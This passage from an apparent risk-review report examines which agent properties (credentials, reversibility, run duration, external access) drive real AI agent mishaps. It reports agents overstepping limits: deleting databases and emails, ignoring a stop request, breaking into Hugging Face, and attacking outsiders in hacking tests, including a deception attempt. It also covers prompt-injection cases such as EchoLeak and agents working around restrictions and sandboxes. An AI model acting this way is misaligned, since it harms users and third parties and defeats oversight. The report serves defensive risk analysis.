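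There is good evidence for this. The customer who lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS made much the same mistake and mentioned no agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes Google Cloud deleting the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Without a backup at another provider, the fund would have lost all the data it kept there. Abdelwahab says that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from any automated script. Crane himself puts much of the blame on Railway, and most of his proposed remedies, such as narrower tokens and backups stored elsewhere, would also protect a company from its own staff.

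People can also be too quick to blame an agent. Wang, Alam and colleagues came across a headline that said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found that a person had made the mistake.

The objection is weaker about how often such faults cause harm. A deployment script runs the commands someone wrote for it and usually stops with an error if a sign-in fails. The PocketOS agent instead looked through other files, found a token and used it for a purpose nobody had intended. A person could have done the same, but most employees who hit a sign-in problem in a test system would ask a colleague before deleting anything. The forgotten token might have stayed in its file for years without causing harm if nothing had searched for it.

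Abdelwahab makes a similar point from Railway's side. He argues that a person who types a command generally knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Railway has an interest in shifting some of the blame to the agent, but its product also treats people and agents differently. According to its documentation, the command for deleting files on a volume blocks AI agents and requires a person to run it.

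The experiments also show that a fault in an agent's environment doesn't determine the outcome by itself. In the Replit test, every model faced the same shared database, but GPT-5.6-luna never wiped it and others did. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models, across a range of their replications. In 64 sessions, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files that contained no data. According to the AI model that judged the transcripts, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in all 164.

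The researchers also tested replications in which a model had caused harm in at least two of three sessions, this time adding a note after each tool's output that stated the hazard and its consequence. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, and at least one still caused harm in about 60% of sessions. A fixed script would have run the same commands with or without the note. Part of the risk therefore comes from how an agent responds to what it reads, and fixing the company's security faults doesn't remove it.

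Even if the objection were entirely right, it wouldn't help a reviewer who relies on the autonomy level. The level doesn't record a forgotten token, whether that counts as a security fault or an agent risk, and someone has to find the token before the agent does. As the objection shows, a level-based review can do the least damage in a company whose security team already limits every token, keeps test systems apart from live ones and practises restoring its backups. PocketOS was using a flagship model with explicit safety rules in its project settings, but hadn't realised that its domain token could delete a database.

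## Run duration

A forgotten token does harm only if an agent finds it, and an agent that works all day has more chances to find it than one that works for a minute, even though both could be rated level 5. A reviewer can measure a run in hours or steps, but the number of steps between human checks is usually a better guide to how many chances the agent has to go wrong.

### The chance of at least one error

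Suppose every step has the same chance p of a harmful error, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single step goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n steps in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. It follows that:

**chance of at least one harmful error = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each step has an independent one in 2,000 chance of a harmful error, an agent that takes 20 steps has about a 1% chance of making at least one, and an agent that takes 2,000 steps has about a 63% chance.

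A hundred jobs of 20 steps each have the same 63% chance of an error, in total, as one run of 2,000 steps. But with short jobs, a person can check each result and correct a mistake before the next job starts.

Real errors also don't arrive so evenly. The table shows how the chance of trouble changes if the same number of errors comes in batches of ten, or if the agent repairs half its errors before they do harm.

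| Steps | Independent errors | Errors in batches of ten | Half of the errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 10% | 39% |

Batches make bad runs rarer, but each bad run then contains ten errors. Some evidence suggests that errors depend on the situation. Wang, Alam and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose that step again several times. They counted only 14 sessions as rare slips, in which the model seldom repeated the mistake. The risk in these sessions came mostly from reaching a particular hazard, so a long run in a safe environment may add little risk. But every replication contains a known hazard, so random slips may be more common in everyday work.

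Agents repair some of their errors, but a repair can make things worse. This seems rare, at least among reported incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues labelled 2 of 199 incidents as cases in which an agent's recovery from an error escalated into harm.

The formula is least accurate when later steps build on an earlier mistake. If an agent confuses the live database with the test copy, every later command goes to the wrong database. The chance of an error at each step jumps from small to close to 1, and the damage depends on how soon someone notices.

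### Checks that come too late

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and, at a random moment, makes a mistake that spoils everything it does afterwards. If a person checks its work once an hour, the mistake will have lasted half an hour on average, and about 50 actions will need correcting. If a person checks once a day, the averages are 12 hours and 1,200 actions. The agent makes such mistakes no more often in the second case, but each one leaves 24 times as many actions to correct.

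A person who checks a run only at the end can't prevent damage, so the check helps most when someone can still undo it. A run left unchecked from Friday evening to Monday morning could outlast even Railway's 48-hour delay.

A company can shorten the gap without having someone watch all day if it sets a limit that pauses the agent at, say, its twentieth deletion. Hua and colleagues include limits on the number of actions, total amounts and repeated calls among the rules an agent's provider could promise to keep, though their insurance scheme uses them to compensate users after an agent breaks a rule.

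### How long agents run

One of the best-known measures of long tasks comes from the nonprofit METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. An agent might finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes. In that case, a reviewer should record a run of 20 minutes and also ask who has time to check that much work.

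Anthropic measured how long Claude Code actually runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew quickly. The duration that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work. These figures cover interactive use of one coding product, so they are weak evidence about agents that companies leave to work overnight.

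OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) discusses models that may act on their own for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI had given some staff access to one such model. When the model encountered a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused internal use after several incidents that its existing tests had not anticipated. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

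OpenAI's reason for the monitor is that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the steps together lead to something the user would never have approved. A person at an approval gate who sees one action at a time could miss this, even if they read every request.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the length of the runs. It gives no incident rates for short and long runs, and the model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so the model might have caused problems on shorter tasks too. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it built both the model and the safeguards.

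### Instructions lost in summaries

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training could improve this. It doesn't say why they forgot. One known cause is compaction, which shortens an agent's history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the history approaches that limit, the program that runs the agent usually has the model summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary. If the summary leaves out a rule that appears nowhere else, the agent no longer has the rule.

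In February 2026, this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

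A reviewer would probably have rated this agent level 4 because it was supposed to wait for approval. After it lost that instruction, it behaved like a level 5 agent that ignored its off switch. Yue's approval gate was only a sentence in the conversation, not a separate component like the one Reavis describes. A level 4 rating that depends on such an instruction can become wrong during a run.

Compaction depends on the amount of text, not the hours elapsed, so one large inbox can trigger it even in a short run. Yue's messages to the agent in the screenshot she posted span three minutes, from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m.

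The explanation comes from Yue, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. She had also deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the case, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 33 sessions. This result doesn't support her account, though the rebuild may have differed from the original in some important way.

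*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that compaction can have this effect. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some unrelated work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while the full history was in view. After a single summary, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the same action in 47% of sessions, so one summary undid roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect. In a separate test with four rounds of summaries, the violation rate reached 78%.

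Chen also tested whether the length of the history caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, followed the rule throughout an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens (words or parts of words). With a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Restoring the rule to the same summary eliminated the violations, so omitting it had caused them, at least in this model. But long runs can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the test doesn't rule out that models also break rules that are still present in a much longer history.

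Chen deliberately made the summaries short, which probably exaggerates the problem. Violations fell from 28% to 7% as the summaries' word limit rose from 15 to 300. Most of the rules were also ordinary company policies. Models usually still refused requests they would have refused without a rule, such as requests to reveal a customer's social security number.

More realistic runs show the same kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, with up to six hours for each task. On average, the agents left about one rule out of their first summary and about two out of their tenth, although they were explicitly asked to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

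Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries kept about 81% of these, far more than the 17% in an earlier test of mostly open-weight models. They left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what the agent should not do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. It can also work out what it was building by rereading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

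An agent that loses a rule when its context is summarized does not necessarily break that rule. In the program-building runs, agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. The agents' task scores also changed little with the number of summaries, except for GPT-5.3-Codex on one benchmark. A company's agents could therefore lose their safety rules without the company seeing any drop in performance.

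The problem is fairly easy to fix. In Chen's tests, violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), which many programs leave out of compaction. Adding the rule again after every summary also brought violations back to zero. A reviewer can ask where each important rule is stored and whether anything outside the model enforces it.

### Harm in short runs

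The evidence that run duration causes harm is weaker than the evidence for credential breadth or reversibility. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The agent had worked for some time before that, but even a person who checked on it every minute would probably have been too late to prevent the loss.

Most of the harm in matched replications also came quickly. Each of Wang, Alam and colleagues' five models had a median session length between 3 and 12 turns, with one action per turn. When they tried to produce harm in the 51 replications that had caused none at first, giving the agent more turns accounted for only three of the successes. However, they capped sessions at 10 to 26 turns, depending on the simulation, so the experiments could hardly have detected a failure that takes a day to develop. Their catalogue doesn't label incidents by run length, so it can't show whether long runs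 cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

A direct test would give the same agent the same work and vary only how long it runs before a person checks it. None of these studies did that. Chen came closest, but varied the summaries, not the length of the run. The case for considering duration rests on arithmetic, good evidence that summaries lose rules, and a few incidents whose causes are uncertain.

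Even in the OpenClaw case, the harm depended partly on the agent's credentials. Yue wanted the agent to suggest deletions before making any, and an agent needs only read access to make suggestions. If she had withheld permission to delete until she had reviewed the suggestions, the agent could not have deleted any emails before then, even after forgetting her instruction.

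## Access to external parties

Anyone who knew Yue's email address could also have put text in front of her agent. External access includes both inward access, which is who can put content in front of an agent, and outward access, which is whom the agent can reach. An agent that sorts letters from the public into folders has only inward access, while one that posts a company's own press releases has only outward access.

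### Two assistants at level 1

Suppose a law firm runs two assistants at level 1, meaning they work only when an employee asks them something. The file assistant summarises documents in the firm's own folders. The mail assistant does this too, but can also read the employee's incoming mail and load pictures and pages from outside addresses.

An outsider can plant instructions for the mail assistant by sending an email. To plant them for the file assistant, the outsider has to get a document into the firm's folders, which is possible because a law firm keeps many contracts and letters that other people wrote. The mail assistant can also send information out, because its requests to an outside address can carry data to whoever runs that address. Instructions planted for the file assistant could only distort its summaries, not send a client's file to a stranger.

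In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An outsider's email could cause Copilot to leak information the user had access to, which according to Fortune (2025) could include emails, spreadsheets and chats. The user didn't have to click on the email. Kumar and colleagues give EchoLeak the lowest of their four autonomy labels, "assistant", because Copilot retrieved the email while answering a user's request and had no continuing task of its own.

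Nobody has documented harm to a customer, and Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists exploitation as "none" but technical impact as "total". But the exposure may have lasted for months, because Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, as Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

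At level 1, the user starts every piece of work, but this offered little protection against EchoLeak. The user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question for the attack to work, and had no reason to suspect that the answer would involve a stranger's instructions.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak fits a more general warning from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

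- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

The danger arises because a model receives its user's request and the content it reads as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, since the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to receive the data.

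Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks. Vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no vendor can do this for people who combine tools from different suppliers. A user might connect one tool that reads private files and another that browses the web, and each could be reasonably safe on its own.

He also distrusts filters whose makers say they block 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

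Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule, meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions such as deleting a file or booking a flight, so Meta's rule also covers damage that involves no theft.

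Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must use some other reliable check. The table applies the rule to the two assistants, the invoice agent from earlier sections, and a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems, which is one of Meta's examples. The levels are approximate.

| Agent | Level | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Can change or send | What the rule requires |
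|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File assistant | 1 | Little | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Mail assistant | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval, or removal of one property |
| Invoice agent | 4 | Yes, suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | Approval, which the clerk provides for payments |
| Internal coding agent | 5 | No, the company filters it | Yes | Yes | Nothing further |

Neither Willison nor Meta refers to an autonomy level. The coding agent satisfies Meta's rule even though people rarely intervene in its work, while the mail assistant breaks the rule even at the lowest autonomy level. Under the rule, human supervision matters only when an agent has all three properties.

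An approval gate like the one at level 4, which a defender of levels could propose as the remedy, works only if it covers the right actions. The invoice agent's clerk approves payments, but would never see a request to load an outside address unless the company also required approval for it.

Meta's rule also depends on the order of an agent's actions. An agent may browse the web and later open private files in the same session, as long as it loses its ability to communicate before it opens them. A reviewer therefore has to know which tools are available at the same time, which a plain list of tools doesn't show. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a request without reading it.

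### What current models resist

For well-known attacks, Willison's 2025 claim that a model asked to summarise a malicious web page would very probably follow the page's instructions is now partly out of date. As part of their matched replications, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt twelve public prompt-injection exploits against real products, including EchoLeak. The five current models they tested caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, so the models usually saw the attack and didn't carry it out.

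The result is less reassuring than it looks because some public reports leave out product details that the attack needs. In later rounds, the researchers restored these details where they could and reran eight of the exploits. Five of the eight then worked on the older model GPT-4.1-mini, and between zero and four worked on each of the five current models. EchoLeak did not work on any model.

The models also did worse on attacks that didn't copy a public exploit, and these attacks caused almost all the harm from planted instructions. The models may do worse on them because developers train them against published attacks. The table gives the share of sessions with harm for all replications of planted instructions, and for those in which a component was malicious or had changed after approval. A component is a third-party tool, extension or software package that the agent uses.

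| Model | Planted instructions (43 replications) | Malicious or altered components (13 replications) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with planted instructions, but it caused harm in most sessions with a bad component. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a stranger's email, but a component is harder to suspect because the user has asked the agent to install or use it, so the agent follows the setup steps.

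The component figures reflect the components as well as the models' judgement. In two replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so an agent that sends any mail causes harm. There are also only 13 replications, or about 39 sessions per model.

Inward access should therefore include suppliers as well as strangers. A reviewer can ask who wrote each tool and who can change it after the company has approved it. In one replication, a tool changed after approval. Wang, Alam and colleagues recorded harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval depended on the tool's name. They recorded none in 16 when it depended on a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the tool's description does. A hash can't reveal that a tool was malicious from the start, so someone still has to examine the tool before the first approval.

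The reviewer should also record which model the agent uses. Across the replications, the choice of model explained very little of the variation in harm, but for planted instructions the rates ranged from 0% to 28% between models. A company that switches to a cheaper model could make its mail assistant much more likely to follow planted instructions without changing the assistant's autonomy level, tools or passwords.

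### The Hugging Face breach

An agent that can reach external parties can endanger people who never chose to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. It had intended to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part directly over six days.

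Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. As of the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the breach affected partners' or customers' data, and it didn't know whose model was responsible. It replaced the credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to change their access tokens. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

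OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks. CyberScoop reports that the company will restrict network access during tests, alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and automatically pause work if nobody resolves them.

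A reviewer who read OpenAI's plan for these agents would have found no outside parties to list, because the plan described the access OpenAI meant to give. The breach depended on what the agents could actually reach, so for a capable agent, a reviewer should also ask who would be exposed if a barrier failed and how soon anyone would notice.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt a stage that came before the break-in, but not the break-in itself. In that stage, agents that couldn't finish their task began to message one another on a board that nobody had assigned to them. The researchers ran 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed. When the agents' settings listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 without a key posted requests for help. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, a rule prohibited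 the agents from messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 without a key did so anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that may have encouraged them. The researchers recommend keeping shared services out of the agents' environment altogether.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

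In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour, notified the people and organisations affected, and worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

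Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. These percentages are rough because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

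All seven models had the same open connection, and a reviewer would presumably have given them the same autonomy level. Open access made the actions possible, but the choice of model seems to have strongly influenced whether they happened.

These agents would probably have satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, because AISI had isolated them from its other systems and they had no private data to steal. Meta reasons that prompt injection can do no meaningful harm under those conditions, which is a fair assumption about harm to the agent's owner. In AISI's runs, however, the people at risk were outsiders, and no attacker had misled the agents. A reviewer who applies the Rule of Two therefore still has to consider whom the agent could harm on its own initiative.

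### Whether hacking tests say anything about office agents

Both incidents happened during hacking tests, so they may seem like weak evidence about an agent that processes invoices. Testers give agents a hard problem, remove safeguards and tell them to break into something. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places AISI's runs in a growing series of disclosures, all from cybersecurity evaluations.

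The testers' own accounts support this objection well. AISI says that errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. It can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's settings and instructions.

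The rate at which AISI's agents attacked outsiders, 10 of 122 runs (8%), therefore doesn't predict the rate for an office agent. But even a much lower rate can still matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If an agent attacked outside systems in 1% of test runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 10,000, and a company with 50,000 runs a month would have about five. OpenAI's figure is for ChatGPT's settings, and a company that builds its own agent on the same model writes its own instructions, so it may not get the same reduction.

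Agents have also reached outsiders during ordinary work. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe coding agents that published internal screenshots in public code repositories without being asked to. The agents were doing an ordinary coding job, no attacker was involved, and no one had to confirm publication. Because the agents used employees' own accounts, the employees would have appeared to outsiders to have published the screenshots themselves. The researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour with Codex CLI or Claude Code in three sessions each, so it may be rare in these products, or their reconstruction may have lacked whatever prompted it. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was likewise researching public spending, not taking a hacking test.

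The lack of reports from ordinary deployments is weak evidence of safety, because most companies watch their agents less closely than a testing institute does. AISI has its own security team and still took up to three days to discover what its agents were doing. A small firm might not learn of such an incident until someone outside the firm complained.

The tests are most useful for deciding what access to give an agent, because that decision doesn't require a reliable estimate of how often the agent will misbehave. AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools, so a list of approved download sites might have been enough. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

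## Which hidden properties drive real mishaps and how reviews miss them

In the catalogue behind the matched replications, 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world involved no attacker. From 253 reports, Wang, Alam and colleagues kept 199 incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which the agent's own choice of action caused harm or served an attacker's goal. Of the other 127 incidents, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from developers' evaluations of their models, and 10 came from reports about attack campaigns.

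Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents. A company that based its reviews on published attacks would prepare for a small part of the recorded harm. The real gap may be narrower, since a careful data theft is more likely to go unnoticed than a deleted database.

### The causes of the recorded harm

Wang, Alam and colleagues gave each incident one root cause. The table shows how often each cause appears in the whole catalogue and among the 72 harmful incidents, ten of which involved an attacker. The last column is this report's interpretation, because the catalogue has no labels for credentials, reversibility or run duration, and its only information on external access is the type of attacker present.

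| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 | The 72 with harm | Hidden properties probably involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, account or amount | 25 | 23 | Credential breadth, reversibility |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require | 27 | 21 | Credential breadth, reversibility, sometimes external access |
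| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task, for instance by escaping a test environment | 27 | 10 | Credential breadth, external access |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 | Run duration, if the agent lost the rule along the way |
| Untrusted instruction | Followed instructions in outside content | 82 | 2 | External access |
| Other causes | Used a malicious component, stated false facts, made an error worse or gave in to persuasion | 30 | 9 | Varies |

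An agent can delete the wrong database only if its credentials work there, so the risk of wrong-target incidents depends on how many systems its credentials can access. Financial losses similarly depend on how much an agent can transfer. One agent transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency after a token amount appeared in the wrong unit. A $1,000 transfer limit would have kept the loss small even with the same mistake.

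Unchecked authority fits the four properties less well because it includes both missing limits or scopes, which concern credentials, and missing confirmations, which an autonomy level does record. The published counts don't separate the two, so some of the 21 incidents may support relying on the level.

Reviewers can learn less about office agents from goal overreach, because 21 of the 27 cases took place in developers' evaluation environments. Instruction disregard may depend more on the model than on the deployment, except where a summary left out the instruction, as Yue believes happened with her inbox.

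Reversibility determines how much damage remains after a mishap, but doesn't trigger one. It probably mattered often, since data loss was the most common harm, accounting for 32 of the 72 incidents. The catalogue's labels don't show how many owners got their data back. Data disclosure and containment breaches, in which an agent leaves the environment meant to confine it, followed with 10 incidents each.

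The labels are fairly reliable but not exact. Two AI models from different companies chose them, and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, settled their disagreements. One of the researchers then read 30 random incidents and agreed with the root cause every time. When GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the existing labels, it chose the same root cause in 55. This wasn't an independent check, because GPT-5.6-luna had settled some of the original labels. Its choices differed in the other 17 incidents, which leaves those labels in doubt and makes the difference between 23 wrong targets and 21 cases of unchecked authority too small to be meaningful.

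The replications support the finding that agents need no attacker to do harm: the five main models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions without one, and each caused harm less often when the hazard was planted instructions. Models caused harm in 29% to 44% of sessions that rebuilt cases of unchecked authority, but in only 17% to 21% of those that rebuilt wrong-target cases. Wrong-target mistakes are reported most often, but they may not be the ones that current models repeat most readily. This comparison is limited because some wrong-target cases, such as the DataTalks.Club deletion, are hard to rebuild.

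### How the coding rule hides credentials

Credential breadth is not one of the catalogue's root causes, and the rule for choosing a cause makes it hard to see. If a report includes several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear, and by the same rule it would count as that whether the agent had a narrow password or an administrator's. The closest label to credential breadth is "unchecked authority", but the labellers could use it only when no other cause fitted.

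*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a 2025 outage in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate" part of a live system, disrupting AWS's cost-analysis service for roughly 13 hours. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", according to a PC Gamer headline that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. Both explanations can be true, since the agent made a bad decision and its access let it carry that decision out.

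The rule suits an experiment about whether other models would make the same decision. A risk reviewer also needs to know the more distant cause, because the company can usually change a password's permissions before an incident but can't change what a model will decide. PocketOS's deletion would probably count as a wrong target too, although a token with narrower permissions would have prevented it.

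Public reports often lack the details needed to trace an incident's distant causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes. Developers submit reports voluntarily and seldom share sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Wang, Alam and colleagues add that reports rarely give the model's version, its standing instructions, or what the agent had read just before the harmful step.

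### Other counts of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, as of June 2026, in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Examples of overreach in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment), getting around safeguards, and using resources the agent wasn't meant to have.

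Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

METR's list would exclude an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy, because the agent didn't mean to act against the user's wishes. The list therefore omits much of what Wang, Alam and colleagues call wrong-target harm. It also depends heavily on a few organisations that looked closely: 18 incidents came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (its published documents about new models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR's two scores can help a reviewer judge how closely to watch an agent, but they don't cover whether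 anyone could undo its actions.

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, report figures closer to those in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 cases in which agents caused damage that affected businesses. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them. Deletion was again prominent, with 65 cases. Another 59 involved weak access controls or agents that bypassed safeguards or gained extra privileges.

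There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Cyera sells protection against the problem it is counting. Its three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and it doesn't explain the difference. It used Claude to sort the records before reviewing them by hand. Its examples include robotaxis that stranded passengers as well as office software. Cyera also wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data, a month after Railway recovered that data.

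Halamish and Tokarev's examples are more useful for run duration, which the other catalogues barely cover. One coding agent kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours, with nothing in place to stop it. At that rate, an hourly check would have caught it after about $1,400 at most, and a $100 spending cap would have stopped it within about five minutes. Another agent made 2.3 million paid requests over a single weekend. They list this as one of three separate incidents that each had a bill of $47,000. Because the sums are identical, some of these may be versions of one story.

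The Agent Incident Registry and the ROGUE-AI catalogue differ most clearly in how many of their incidents involved an attacker. Among the registry's 81 records in which a generative AI system acted and caused realized harm, 34 (42%) were safety failures without an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, the corresponding share is 62 of 72 (86%). Part of the difference arises because the registry includes misuse of agents by their operators, while Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners from ROGUE-AI and put reports of attack campaigns in a separate group. Failures without an attacker are common in both collections, but whether they cause most of the harm depends on which incidents the curator counts.

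### Why the counts give no rates

Like the registry's percentages for autonomy, these counts don't show how much a property raises the chance of harm, because nobody knows how many agents with that property cause no trouble. Suppose someone established that 80% of harmful incidents involved agents with broad credentials. That would sound like strong evidence against broad credentials, but its meaning depends on how common they are among all agents:

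**risk ratio = f × (1 − s) / (s × (1 − f))**

- f is the share of harmful incidents in which the agent had broad credentials.
- s is the share of all agents that have broad credentials.

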